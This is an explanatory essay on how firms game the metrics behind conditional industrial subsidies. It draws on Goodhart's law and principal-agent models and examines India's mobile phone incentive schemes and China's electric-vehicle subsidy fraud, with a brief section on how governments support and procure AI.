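# Metric gaming in conditional industrial subsidies, and how to write conditions for AI support

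## What a conditional subsidy is and how its measure gets gamed

A conditional subsidy is public support that a firm receives only if it meets a stated requirement. The support can be cash, tax relief, cheap inputs such as low-interest loans, or a contract to buy what the firm makes. South Korea and Taiwan tied credit and tax incentives to export targets in the 1960s (Mazzucato and Rodrik, *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, 2023). The United States limited share buybacks by firms that receive semiconductor subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

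Governments attach such requirements because they cannot directly buy what they want, such as a competitive motor industry. Instead, they pay for something they can count, like machines assembled or people hired, and expect a competitive industry to result. A recurring problem is that a firm can sometimes raise the count without making the industry more competitive.

### The four parts of a condition

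A hypothetical factory assembles electric water pumps and imports every motor. The government wants the country to learn to make motors, so it offers the factory $20 for each pump shipped with a motor finished in the country.

The purpose of this condition is to build motor-making skill. The metric is the quantity the government measures to decide whether the firm qualifies and for how much, which here is the number of pumps with a locally finished motor. The check is how officials establish that number. In this case, an inspector compares invoices with shipping records twice a year. The payment is the $20 and the terms on when it arrives and when the government can take it back.

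Accurate inspection cannot fix a bad metric, such as one that counts a motor as "finished in the country" when it arrived in two halves. A good metric also cannot fix a badly designed payment, such as one with a notch, a threshold at which the reward jumps.

A programme run by KfW, a German state-owned bank, clearly shows all four parts of a conditional subsidy. The purpose was to lower energy use in buildings. The metric was a rating that expressed a building's yearly energy use as a percentage of a reference new building's, so a "KfW Efficiency House 55" used 55% as much. The check was a technical certificate, backed by sample inspections and site visits. The payment came after the check. As of 2020, the bank forgave 40% of the loan on a refurbishment that reached the 55 rating, and less for weaker ratings. Even this metric doesn't measure the purpose directly, because the expert who certifies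 a completed building relies on a prediction of how much energy its occupants will use.

### Gaming, fraud and disappointment

Suppose the pump factory starts importing its motors in two halves and bolting them together on site. Every pump now counts, and the managers have told no lies, but the country has gained no knowledge of how to make motors. This is gaming, which means raising the metric without advancing the purpose it stands for, whether or not the firm breaks a rule.

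Fraud is gaming the measure by making false statements. The factory would commit fraud if it claimed the subsidy for pumps it never built, or put a local label on a motor it had imported fully assembled.

A subsidy can also fail without fraud or gaming. The factory builds a proper motor workshop, trains people to wind coils, collects its $20 a pump, and shuts the workshop when the payments end because imported motors are still cheaper. The government got the local motors it paid for but was wrong to expect that production would continue without the subsidy. More auditors would have caught the fraud, but they would not have prevented this failure. They would not have stopped the bolting either unless somebody had first rewritten the definition of a local motor.

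The government can also waste money by subsidizing a firm that had already planned to make its own motors. Mazzucato and Rodrik therefore judge a condition by whether the firm did something it would not otherwise have done. They also apply what they call a much tougher test, whether the public value of the result was worth the cost.

### Three common measures

Much of the industrial evidence concerns three metrics. An assembly-volume subsidy pays for each unit finished in the country, or according to its sales value, regardless of how much of the unit the firm made there. India's mobile phone subsidies are an example. A domestic content requirement sets a minimum share of the product's value or parts that must come from the country. Value added is the product's price minus the cost of the materials and parts the firm bought to make it.

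The three measures can give quite different results for the same pump. If a pump sells for $100 and contains a $40 imported motor and $35 of parts from local suppliers, the factory has assembled one unit, with 60% domestic content and $25 of value added. If the factory then imports the motor in halves for $36 and spends $8 on labour to join them, the unit count stays at one, domestic content rises to 64% and value added rises to $29. The small increases in the two value-based measures reflect how little the factory has added, but the government's count of "local motors" now includes a whole motor.

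But if the factory pays a local supplier $55 for a motor the supplier actually made, domestic content rises to 100% and the factory's own value added falls to $10. A ministry that rewarded each firm's value added would discourage the purchase it wanted.

### Why measures fail

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the quantity of money to guide policy, because past data showed that it had a stable relation to incomes, and therefore to inflation. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law. Its most familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's 1997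 restatement.

British figures from those years illustrate such a collapse. Economists at the Bank of England had fitted equations to data from 1963 to 1971 that predicted the stock of money from incomes, prices and interest rates. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche used them to predict the next ten quarters. The equation for broad money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, predicted too little growth in nine of them, and eight of those errors were more than twice its standard error. The equation for narrow money had only two errors that large. In 1971 the authorities had dropped their ceilings on bank lending and the big banks had ended their agreement on interest rates. Banks then began to compete for large deposits, and customers responded.

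Nobody in this episode was cheating on a target. A relation broke, and Hacche thought the most likely reason was a change in the rules around it. Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) describes the original remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation, and Goodhart (2007), in *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, says the credit for undermining monetarism came "without much justification". The law is therefore weak grounds for predicting that a particular subsidy metric will fail, and is better read as a warning about evidence. Countries with many local motors may well have many skilled motor-makers, but that pattern formed without subsidies for local motors and may not hold once they are introduced.

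*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) makes the same point with wedding rings. Ring sales may predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings. Steele also compares the law with the economist Robert Lucas's more hopeful argument that a forecast can stay accurate after a policy change if the forecaster accounts for how people will react. For a subsidy, that means working out what a firm would do once the money is on offer.

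*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the "principal") who wants several things from a worker (the "agent") but can measure only some of them. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and teach what the tests covered instead.

A simplified version of their model shows why the fear is reasonable. Let the agent put effort t₁ into measured work and t₂ into unmeasured work, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. If the contract pays a for each unit of t₁ and nothing for t₂, the agent's payoff is

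a·t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂).

Moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one takes the agent no extra effort and earns the bonus a, so the agent moves every hour, however small a is. If a is zero, the agent has no reason to favour either task, and a teacher who will do a decent day's work for a salary can spread it over both. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus even when good measures of some of the work exist. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measurable one should be. Their other remedies include giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and restricting what else the agent may do.

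The argument for a fixed wage does not apply very well to firms. Teachers do some good teaching without a bonus, but the pump factory does not already make motors at a loss, and a flat grant with no metric would give it no reason to start. The argument does apply to things the firm would otherwise do for its own reasons, such as testing its pumps properly, which a large payment per unit can crowd out.

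Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, found that a contract tied to anything other than the principal's real objective will generally give imperfect incentives, even when the agent is risk-neutral. How much the principal loses depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Somebody drafting a subsidy can therefore ask whether its purpose would advance at all if the firm raised the metric by one unit in the cheapest way available.

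### The firm's comparison

The cheapest method is a matter of arithmetic. A firm games when faking a unit of the metric costs less than both the real thing and the payment. If it runs a risk of getting caught, the cost of faking includes that risk:

expected cost of faking = c + p × (s + F),

where c is the direct cost of faking one unit, p the chance that inspectors catch it, s the payment the firm would then lose and F the penalty on top.

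For the pump factory, s is $20. A motor really made in the country costs $15 more than an imported one, and a bolted motor costs $4 more. The penalty is also $20.

| What the factory does | Extra cost per motor | Expected loss if caught | Gain after the $20 payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the motor in the country | $15 | $0 | $5 |
| Bolts halves together, rules allow it | $4 | $0 | $16 |
| Bolts halves together, banned, 10% chance of detection | $4 | $4 | $12 |
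| Bolts halves together, banned, 30% chance of detection | $4 | $12 | $4 |

If the government bans bolting and catches one case in ten, bolting is still more than twice as profitable as honest work. To make honest work more profitable, the government could raise the chance of detection above 27.5%, or keep it at 10% and raise the penalty above $90, which is four and a half times the payment. It could also change the metric. Suppose a motor counted only if workers in the country had wound its coils, and faking that cost $12 instead of $4. At 10% detection, the expected cost of faking would be $16, and making the real motor would be more profitable.

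Now suppose the real motor costs $25 more than the import. The $20 subsidy no longer covers the difference, so the factory won't make real motors however strict the inspection. It keeps bolting until the chance of detection passes 40%, then goes back to imported motors and stops claiming the subsidy. An official who saw only the claims would mistake the first stage for success and the second for the collapse of a promising industry.

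The comparison is incomplete. Some managers will not cheat however much they would gain, and a firm with a valuable reputation loses more than F when a newspaper finds the motor halves. Inspectors who find one bad motor may also recheck all the others, which raises the possible loss. On the other hand, Goodhart's encyclopedia entry notes that authorities that have set a target want to show success and may overlook manipulation to claim it. In the formula, this is a low p chosen by the people responsible for p.

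### What governments ask for in return

Mazzucato and Rodrik sort subsidy conditions along four dimensions. The first is the behaviour the government wants to change. It may want access, meaning fair and affordable supply of the product, as when AstraZeneca agreed to produce its Covid vaccine on a non-profit basis. It may want to direct the firm towards a social goal such as lower emissions, or to take a share of the profits, as Israel does through royalties on research it has funded. Or it may require the firm to reinvest profits in research or training.

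Their other dimensions are whether conditions are fixed or negotiated with each firm, how the government and the firm share losses and gains, and whether there are measurable criteria and someone assigned to monitor them. Germany's climate contracts for heavy industry specify all three. Firms compete to ask for the lowest subsidy per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, report their verified emissions savings every year, and pay money back if the cleaner process becomes cheaper than the old one.

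Scotland's leasing of seabed for wind farms shows a risk of negotiating conditions. Each developer wrote its own statement of what it would spend on the supply chain, and could update it before the lease. It forfeited the final lease only if it spent less than 25% of the commitment in the last version. A developer could make this condition easier to meet by promising less, and Mazzucato and Rodrik list understated commitments among the government's risks.

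They use "conditionality" more narrowly than "conditional subsidy" is used here. Under their definition, the government must also ask for something the subsidy does not directly reward, such as higher wages, so an export subsidy that produces exports does not qualify. The pump factory's $20 would not qualify either, but a duty to train apprentices in exchange for it would. Both kinds of condition need a metric, which a firm can game.

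Mazzucato and Rodrik also advise governments to fix the goal and leave the method open, as the Apollo programme did, because a long list of requirements stifles innovation. That advice is sound where meeting the metric nearly guarantees achieving the purpose, as with a Moon landing. Where it doesn't, firms can use the same freedom to meet the metric without serving the purpose, as with the bolted motor. Venugopalan, a former practitioner-in-residence at Harvard, reads the cases as showing that conditions work when they are clear, monitorable and enforced. That is plausible, but Mazzucato and Rodrik set out to describe the variety of conditions, not to estimate their effects.

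### The forms that support for AI takes

Conditions on AI support often use three technical terms. An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the many simple, parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and buyers use to compare models.

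Governments support AI with much the same instruments they use for other industries. Building grants help to pay for chip factories and data centres. CHIPS Act grants carry conditions ranging from childcare for workers to a limit, which Pamilih describes, on expanding chip production in "countries of concern". Computing vouchers are credits that a researcher or young company can spend on accelerator time at an approved provider. The government may also buy computing time from an operator, under a contract that has to specify the chips, the number of hours and the level of reliability.

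Governments buy AI models and cloud services for their own use through public procurement. Agencies score rival bids, and benchmark results are convenient to score. A developer that trains its model on the benchmark's own questions can raise its result without making the model better at the agency's work.

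## Paying for assembled units: mobile phones in India

Between 2020 and March 2026 the Indian government paid selected manufacturers a percentage of the price of the additional phones they finished in India. Officials wanted this assembly-volume subsidy to greatly increase production and exports, and to raise the share of Indian work in each phone. *Production Linked Incentive (PLI) Scheme* (2021), a factsheet from the government's press office, PIB, forecast that domestic value added in phones would rise from 15–20% to 35–40%. Production beat its target, but value added had reached only about 20% shortly before the scheme ended, according to the Free Press Journal (2026), and the ministry's latest figure is 23%.

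### How the 2020 scheme worked

The scheme had room for few firms. According to *Production Linked Incentive (PLI) Scheme for Large Scale Electronics Manufacturing*, from the industry association ELCINA, the electronics ministry's guidelines gave five places to phone makers with worldwide phone manufacturing revenue above ₹100 billion (about $1.3 billion) in 2019-20, five to Indian-owned phone makers with revenue above ₹1 billion, and ten to component makers. If too many firms qualified, the ministry took the largest.

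Each firm then had to meet two targets every year. The first was cumulative investment, mainly in machinery and research. The second was the increase in sales over 2019-20. The large phone makers faced these:

| Year | Investment since April 2020 | Sales above 2019-20 | Payment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹2.5 billion | ₹40 billion | 6% |
| 2 | ₹5 billion | ₹80 billion | 6% |
| 3 | ₹7.5 billion | ₹150 billion | 5% |
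| 4 | ₹10 billion | ₹200 billion | 5% |
| 5 | no new target | ₹250 billion | 4% |

A firm that missed either target received nothing for that year, though it could claim again later. ELCINA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Production Linked Incentive (PLI) Scheme* adds that second-hand machinery could make up any share of a firm's investment, provided an engineer certified its value and that it had at least five years of life left.

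The payment was the year's rate multiplied by the increase in sales of phones that the factory invoiced at ₹15,000 (about $200) or more. Cheaper phones counted toward a large firm's sales target but earned it no subsidy. The government capped each firm's payment at an equal share of the year's budget, then gave any money left unearned to firms that had earned more than their caps.

The guidelines also define domestic value added as the share of net sales left after subtracting foreign materials and services. Applicants had to submit a five-year plan for raising this share, and the ministry recorded the plan in the approval letter, but no payment depended on carrying it out.

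The subsidy's definition of manufacturing covered any processing that produced a new product with a distinct name and character, so a factory could qualify for the subsidy by assembling imported kits. A completely knocked-down kit contains all of a product's parts, unassembled. In a semi-knocked-down kit, workers abroad have already joined some of the parts, so a phone might arrive as a finished circuit board, a screen fixed in its frame, a battery and a back cover.

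### A $300 phone

A hypothetical phone shows how large the payment could be compared with the work it rewarded. The phone leaves an Indian factory at an invoice price of $300, of which assembly and testing account for $12. That 4% share comes from an industry estimate for Foxconn's work on an iPhone 12 model, which Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, Chauhan and Lamba cite in a 2023 note that The Wire republished. In one version of the phone, nearly all the parts are imported, while in the other, Indian suppliers make $40 more of the parts from Indian materials.

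| | Mostly imported parts | More Indian parts |
|---|---|---|
| Imported parts | $280 | $240 |
| Indian parts and packaging | $8 | $48 |
| Assembly and testing in India | $12 | $12 |
| Invoice price | $300 | $300 |
| Value added in India | $20 (7%) | $60 (20%) |
| Payment at 6% | $18 | $18 |
| Payment as a share of value added | 90% | 30% |

On the first phone, the government pays nearly as much as the value added in India, before counting the tax breaks, power and land that state governments also offer. On the second, it pays less than a third of it. Official estimates of value added are closer to the second phone, but Apple's phones may be closer to the first. Deccan Chronicle's *Moving Out iPhone Production to Benefit India* cites an estimate by the Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, that India's share of a $1,000 iPhone is under $30.

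The second-to-last row of the table, where the payment is $18 in both columns, matters more for a firm's decisions than the last row. If the Indian parts cost $4 more than imports, a factory that buys them loses $4 and gets no extra subsidy. It can raise its subsidy by fitting a better imported camera instead. A camera that adds $20 to the invoice price raises the subsidy by $1.20 but creates no work in India.

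The government had a reason for basing the subsidy on the invoice price. MeitY's page *Production Linked Incentive Scheme (PLI) for Large Scale Electronics Manufacturing* says that making electronics in India costs 8.5% to 11% more than in competing countries because of poor infrastructure, expensive finance, unreliable power and a lack of local suppliers. On that view, the 6% compensates a firm for locating in India and should not be judged against value added. But if the extra cost is a percentage of the invoice price, it comes to at least $25.50 on the $300 phone. That is more than the first factory's total spending in India, so most of it would have to come from moving and financing imported parts.

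### The dispute over imports

Rajan, Chauhan and Lamba asked whether India had really become a phone manufacturing power. They found that its combined trade deficit in phones and parts had widened from $12.7 billion in fiscal 2017 to $23.1 billion in fiscal 2023. The parts they counted were semiconductors, circuit board assemblies, displays, cameras and batteries, and India's imports of these had reached $32.4 billion. Supporters of the scheme relied on the figures for finished phones, where imports fell from about $3.6 billion in the year to March 2018 to $1.6 billion in the year to March 2023, while exports rose from $334 million to nearly $11 billion.

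They also noticed that India's trade in finished phones moved into surplus five months after the country imposed a 20% tariff on imported handsets in April 2018. No country builds a phone industry in five months, so they concluded that companies had switched from importing phones to importing kits. This is persuasive evidence about the tariff, but the switch happened two years before the production subsidy began. The subsidy then rewarded more of the same assembly.

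Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior electronics minister at the time, replied that the authors had wrongly assigned every imported part to phones. As India TV (2023) reported, he put the parts that went into phones at $22 billion and the net outflow at $10.9 billion. The two sums compare as follows, for the year to March 2023:

| | Rajan and colleagues | The minister |
|---|---|---|
| Imported parts counted | $32.4 billion (all five types) | $22 billion (about two-thirds) |
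| Finished phones imported | about $1.6 billion | apparently left out |
| Phones exported | about $11 billion | about $11 billion |
| Net outflow | $23.1 billion | $10.9 billion |

The minister was right that laptops, cars and televisions also use chips and displays. Rajan and colleagues' note had acknowledged this and tried assigning 40%, 60% or 80% of the parts to phones. It found a surplus only at 40% or less. The minister's own estimate of that share is about 65%, so both sides agree that India paid more for imported parts than it earned from exported phones, but they disagree about how much more.

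His $22 billion is also hard to reconcile with other official figures. He put India's total phone production that year at $44 billion. *Mobile phone PLI is an India success story* (Business Standard, 2023), by two industry department officials, estimated domestic value added in phones at 14% to 25%, which would put the foreign share of that output at roughly $33 billion to $38 billion. Parts outside the five types, or foreign services such as patent licences, may explain some of the gap. Still, the foreign share implied by the officials' estimate is closer to the critics' import bill than to the minister's.

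A trade deficit is an indirect measure of how much work goes into a phone. If Indians buy twice as many phones, imports of parts can double even if factories make each phone the same way. Rajan and colleagues say they found no improvement after adjusting for rising demand, but their adjustment relied on rough public estimates.

The minister's other objection was that only $10 billion of the $44 billion, about 22%, qualified for the payment in 2023. Critics therefore could not blame the scheme for the whole import bill, nor could the government credit it with the whole rise in production. The subsidy was most clearly connected with exports, since the two officials reported that subsidised firms held 20% of the market but shipped 82% of India's phone exports.

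### Assembly as a first stage

The officials' main defence was that building a components industry takes time. China had spent 25 years building a $1.3 trillion electronics industry, they wrote, and still could not make the semiconductors, memory and advanced displays that account for 45% of a smartphone's value. Vietnam's industry had reached 18% value added after 15 years. They said India had begun with large-scale assembly because suppliers set up where production volumes are high, and would localise components next. Business Today (2023) reported that Chandrasekhar also expected a components industry to build up around the assembly plants.

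Some evidence supports them. *Gains from Mobile Phone Manufacturing in India* (Veeramani 2025) separates the value that phone factories add from the value that their Indian suppliers add. The Week (2025) reports that from the three years ending in 2018-19 to the four years ending in 2022-23, the factories' value added rose from $1.2 billion to $4.6 billion, and the suppliers' from $470 million to $3.3 billion. Higher output and the longer second period would raise both figures, but the suppliers' share of the total also rose, from 28% to 42%, which growth in kit assembly alone would not produce. Veeramani concludes that India should integrate further into global supply chains, and in his abstract he calls local content mandates potentially counterproductive.

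The argument can't be tested without a deadline. The government gave one in its 2021 factsheet, where it said it expected value added of 35–40% within the life of the scheme.

### Who was paid, and what improved

Chidambaran Iyer, who works at the same research centre as Veeramani, was more sceptical in The India Forum's *Assessing the PLI Scheme for Mobile Manufacturing in India* (2025). Phone production rose more than tenfold in the five years before the scheme and by 90% in the four years after 2019-20, with firms outside the scheme contributing a significant part of that later growth. Exports rose from 12% to 31% of production, but imports of parts almost doubled. He inferred that the scheme had encouraged assembly without raising value added.

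Only one of the five Indian-owned phone makers, Padget Electronics, met both the investment and the sales targets. Iyer also estimated that eight subsidised firms had created about 136,000 direct jobs, each costing the government ₹215,000 (roughly $2,600). The cost per job is uncertain because he inferred the number of jobs from the firms' spending on equipment and assumed that these firms had received half of the money.

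Outlook Business' *Centre Likely to Extend or Launch New PLI Scheme for Mobile Manufacturing* puts payouts over the four fiscal years to March 2025 at ₹87 billion, about a fifth of the scheme's ₹410 billion budget. Five companies, Foxconn, Tata Electronics, Pegatron, Samsung and Padget, received nearly 98% of that money. The rules made this concentration likely because they favoured large applicants, paid nothing to firms that narrowly missed their targets, and gave the money that other firms failed to earn to those that had already sold the most.

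The results closely match what the scheme paid for. Free Press Journal's *PLI Scheme For Mobile Manufacturing Exceeds Investment Target By Over 100%* reports figures given to Parliament that put investment at more than twice its target and production 36% above target. Firms had to deliver both to be paid. The scheme paid nothing for jobs, which reached 185,000 against a target of 200,000, or for value added, which reached little more than half the expected level.

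Even the size of the rise in value added is uncertain. Outlook Business reported in August 2026 that value added in phones had grown from about 15% to 23%. Khaitan & Co, a law firm, gives the same percentages for electronics as a whole, measured from 2014-15. The officials in Business Standard had already claimed about 23% for electronics in 2023, and the factsheet had put phones at 15–20% near the start of the scheme. On these figures, the gain in phones under the scheme could be anywhere from three to eight percentage points.

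Assembling kits raised the metric without building any skill in making components, so it meets the definition of gaming even if no firm hid anything. Companies assembled phones because the government paid them to. The measure worked tolerably well for producing and exporting at scale, but it was a bad choice for deepening production. The ministry had defined value added and collected plans for it, then left it out of the payment. Rajan and colleagues think the reason was almost surely legal, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules do not let India tie such a subsidy to value added at home.

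### Paying for components

The government's first correction was to pay component makers directly. The Electronics Component Manufacturing Scheme of 2025 has a budget of ₹229 billion and covers parts such as display and camera modules, circuit board assemblies, resistors and capacitors. Inc42's *Centre To Launch INR 23K Cr PLI Scheme For Electronics Components* reported that payouts would depend on yearly goals for investment, production and employment. Component makers were also eligible for the 2020 scheme, but the government expected them to produce only about 1.5% of that scheme's output.

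The scheme addresses a real gap, since a phone maker cannot buy Indian parts that nobody makes, but it also moves the old problem one step up the supply chain. A camera module is itself an assembly of a sensor, lenses and a small circuit, and a factory can build one from imported pieces, as a phone factory can build a phone. A goal for the value of production does not distinguish this kind of assembly from making the pieces in India, whereas a goal for employment at least requires the factory to employ people. By October 2025 the ministry had approved seven projects, worth ₹55 billion of investment and more than 5,000 jobs, according to PIB's *Driving India’s Electronics Future* (2025). The ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, expected the scheme to take at least two years to lower costs meaningfully.

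### The 2026 phone scheme

On 21 August 2026 the ministry notified a successor, the Mobile Phone Manufacturing Scheme, with ₹625 billion for the five years to March 2031. The base payment is 2.25% to 5% of eligible sales. Makers can earn up to 1.5% more for using Indian components, and Indian brands can earn another 3% for design and research. The target for value added is again 35–40%, but the base payment still requires no minimum, so a kit phone continues to qualify.

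**Counting growth by brand.** In 2020 the ministry measured each applicant company against its own past sales. A brand could therefore move orders from a factory outside the scheme to one inside it, raising the second factory's sales without India making any more phones. Corpseed's *Mobile Phone Manufacturing Scheme (MPMS) 2026* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the notification, says the ministry now adds up a brand's sales across all its contract manufacturers. A new brand must first sell ₹100 billion a year in India, which discourages companies from inventing brands to reset their sales baseline.

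Under the old rules, a firm that had grown once could collect the subsidy on the same extra sales for several years, as long as it met the rising targets. For large manufacturers, the new baseline is the previous year's sales plus 15%, and only sales above it are eligible. The subsidy rate is lower on the first portion of eligible sales and higher on any beyond that.

The change creates an incentive to move sales between years. Suppose a brand sold ₹1,000 billion before the scheme and grows by 20% a year. It could instead delay one month's invoices, ₹100 billion, from the end of the first year to the start of the second:

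| Year | Steady sales | Eligible | Sales with the delay | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹1,200 billion | ₹50 billion | ₹1,100 billion | ₹0 |
| 2 | ₹1,440 billion | ₹60 billion | ₹1,540 billion | ₹275 billion |
| 3 | ₹1,728 billion | ₹72 billion | ₹1,728 billion | ₹0 |
| Total | ₹4,368 billion | ₹182 billion | ₹4,368 billion | ₹275 billion |

The brand sells the same phones but has 51% more eligible sales. The scheme caps payments according to the sales each brand commits to in advance, which may limit the gain.

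A bonus for Indian parts addresses the central flaw of the 2020 scheme, under which buying them earned nothing. The bonus is 0.3% each for display and camera modules, 0.5% for enclosures, and 0.2% each for batteries and USB cables. To earn the bonus for a part, a maker must use Indian-made versions of that part in at least a quarter of the phones it sells in the year.

The display bonus on the $300 phone is at most 90 cents, while the display costs around $46 if displays are 16% of the cost of parts, the share Iyer cites. The bonus applies only to eligible sales, which are about 4% of all sales in the first year of the steady example. If the ministry pays in proportion to the share of phones that carry the Indian part, as the notification's "pro rata" wording suggests, each additional Indian display earns about 4 cents. Smaller Indian brands, which have a fixed baseline, can earn more of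 the 90 cents.

The one-quarter threshold counts units, but the payment depends on sales value, so a company can put Indian parts in its cheapest models and collect the bonus on its expensive ones too. Companies can also exploit the word "localised". The notification specifies batteries "including cells" and cables "including connectors", which prevents a maker from wrapping an imported cell in an Indian case. It has no such wording for displays and cameras, and it left the proof of localisation to later guidelines. The bonus also rewards choosing Indian parts over imported ones, so it may face the WTO objection that Rajan and colleagues raised.

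**Payment for design.** Khaitan & Co argues that a factory assembling a phone designed abroad has little freedom to replace imported components, whereas a designer in India can choose parts with local suppliers in mind. This is the reason for the extra 3% paid on top of the 5% base rate for Indian brands. To qualify, a brand needs Indian management, more than 51% Indian shareholding, trademarks and intellectual property held in India, and its own design and research staff there.

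A company can meet much of that on paper by buying a ready-made foreign design, registering the rights in India and changing the casing. If officials accepted the result as Indian design, the brand would collect 8% of eligible sales, or up to $24 on the $300 kit phone, even though only $20 of the phone's value is added in India. The August notification did not say how many designers or how much research spending would be enough.

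## Paying for sales, capacity or use: electric vehicles, wind and solar power

India's phone scheme paid when a factory invoiced a phone. For products that last for years, such as buses, wind turbines and solar panels, a government can pay on sale or registration, on installation, or gradually with use. Sales are quick to count, but an electric bus reduces air pollution only if it runs in place of a diesel one.

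### Electric buses that nobody had built

China's central government began subsidising electric vehicles in 2009 to cut pollution and build an industry that could lead the world. *Adjustment to subsidies for new energy vehicles in China* (International Council on Clean Transportation, 2017) puts the spending at 33.4 billion yuan (about $5 billion) by the end of 2015. Yearly production rose over that time from a couple of thousand vehicles to about 330,000. *China's electric vehicle industry shaken by scandal* (Mcdonald, 2016) reports that makers could collect up to 500,000 yuan per bus and 50,000 yuan per car. Local governments added their own subsidies.

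The metric was vehicles sold, which officials usually checked by counting the operating licences local registries had issued. ICCT explains that some makers bribed the registry to license vehicles they had not produced. Gardner Business Media's *China Probes Fraud in EV Industry* describes two other suspected methods. Some makers reportedly collected money for tens of thousands of "sold" vehicles that nobody registered. Others sold cars to fleets they managed, then took the cars apart and reused the parts in new ones, so the same parts could earn the subsidy twice.

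In early 2016 the finance ministry began inspecting about 90 manufacturers that had together produced 401,000 vehicles, according to Xu (2016), in *China's Government*. In September it named five for subsidy violations. Fortune's *China Punishes 5 Auto Firms for Green Car Subsidy Violations* (2016) reported that Suzhou Gemsea had fabricated virtually its whole electric-vehicle business, including sales records, manufacturing certificates and licences. The other four, a King Long subsidiary, Chery Wanda Guizhou Bus, Shenzhen Wuzhoulong and Henan Shaolin, had claimed subsidies for vehicles they had not finished. China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* reports 3,547 unfinished or unsold vehicles and 1.01 billion yuan ($146 million) of improper subsidies, or about 285,000 yuan per vehicle.

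The five companies mainly made buses, and an analyst whom Mcdonald interviewed expected any further cases to involve buses too. Subsidies were much larger for buses than for cars, and when a private driver registers a car, officials have someone outside the company who can confirm the sale.

King Long's case was less brazen than Gemsea's. Huanqiu's *骗补”引发行业震荡 新能源汽车“淘汰赛”开启* (2016) reports that 1,683 of its vehicles were licensed but unfinished at the end of 2015. Subsidy rates fell from 2016, so a maker with late orders had an incentive to license its buses early. Some buses may have reached the road a few months later, but the claims were still false. The ministry moved to take back 519 million yuan and fined the company another 259 million.

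That fine, half of the improper payment, was the standard one for claiming on unfinished vehicles, so F is half of s in the pump factory's formula. If a false licence costs almost nothing, a firm gains one yuan for each yuan it claims, but must repay that yuan and a further half yuan if inspectors catch it. Cheating therefore pays on average until the chance of detection reaches two-thirds. The ministry also barred all five firms from later subsidies, and Gemsea lost its right to make vehicles. From 2017, managers could face civil charges.

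Some firms built the vehicles but fitted weaker batteries than they had declared. Fortune's *Why China is Punishing These Electric Carmakers* (2016) reported problems in 2,395 vehicles from Lifan and 1,176 from Chongqing Hengtong. According to Huanqiu, 1,353 of the Lifan vehicles had fewer battery cells than the company had registered. Counting licences could not have revealed this, because the vehicles existed and had owners.

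### How much money was involved

Press reports put the sum involved in Chinese electric-vehicle subsidy fraud at between 489 million and 10 billion yuan, but their figures count different things. The main figures appear in Caixin's *Electric-Vehicle Makers Face Sanctions For False Claims* (2016), in Pan, in *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud*, in Wang (2017), in *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b*, and in TopAuto's *R2.15 billion problem for Chinese car brands*.

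| Amount (yuan) | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 489 million | Five named makers, apparently without King Long | Caixin, Pan |
| 1.01 billion | All five named makers, claims for 2015 | China Daily, Fortune |
| 1.67 billion | Cheating that national auditors reported in 2017 | Wang |
| 2.3 billion | Money the government had recovered by March 2017 | Pan |
| 9.3 to 10 billion | Estimates for the whole industry | TopAuto, Pan |

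Caixin described its lower figure as the total for five companies, but it almost certainly omits King Long, since 1.01 billion less King Long's 520 million is 490 million. The government recovered more than twice what the five had taken, so other firms must have paid money back too. The largest figure is the least certain. TopAuto traces it to estimates in the *People's Daily* that covered dozens of companies. If it is right, firms fraudulently obtained more than a quarter of the subsidies paid since 2009, and the government had recovered about a quarter of the money obtained by fraud.

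The scandal also hurt honest makers. The government cut the subsidy and raised its requirements, and in the confusion electric-vehicle sales fell to 5,682 in January 2017, 74% below the previous January.

### Real vehicles that hardly moved

Catching every phantom bus would still have left many real vehicles barely used. National auditors examined 35,500 electric vehicles that 16 companies had bought, and found that 2,200 had stood unused for at least a year and 17,200, almost half, covered less than 3,000 km a year. The makers had met the condition because these vehicles existed, but most of the pollution the vehicles could have prevented continued.

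Large subsidies made such purchases easy. In another sample of 6,801 vehicles, the auditors found 3,511 electric buses whose subsidies exceeded 70% of the sale price. A fleet owner who pays less than 30% of the price loses little by leaving the bus unused.

Some owners may also have had nowhere to charge. The Guangzhou Audit Bureau reported in *广州市新能源汽车推广应用项目绩效专项审计调查结果* (2018) that the city had put 14,600 electric vehicles into service by the end of 2015, 146% of its target, but had completed only 40% of its planned chargers.

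### Paying after 20,000 kilometres

From 2017 the central government required vehicles sold to anyone other than a private buyer to be driven at least 30,000 km before the maker could collect the subsidy. Officials would read the distance from the odometer and other data, and every new electric vehicle had to carry a monitoring device. At 3,000 km a year, a vehicle would have taken ten years to qualify.

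The government softened the rule in February 2018. The notice, printed in full in Huanqiu's *补贴收紧/门槛提高 新能源车财政补贴新政发布* (2018), set the new distance at 20,000 km and let makers collect part of the money when the buyer registered the vehicle. It exempted private cars, official government cars, street-cleaning vehicles and airport vehicles. It also introduced random tests of batteries and energy use, which address the Lifan problem.

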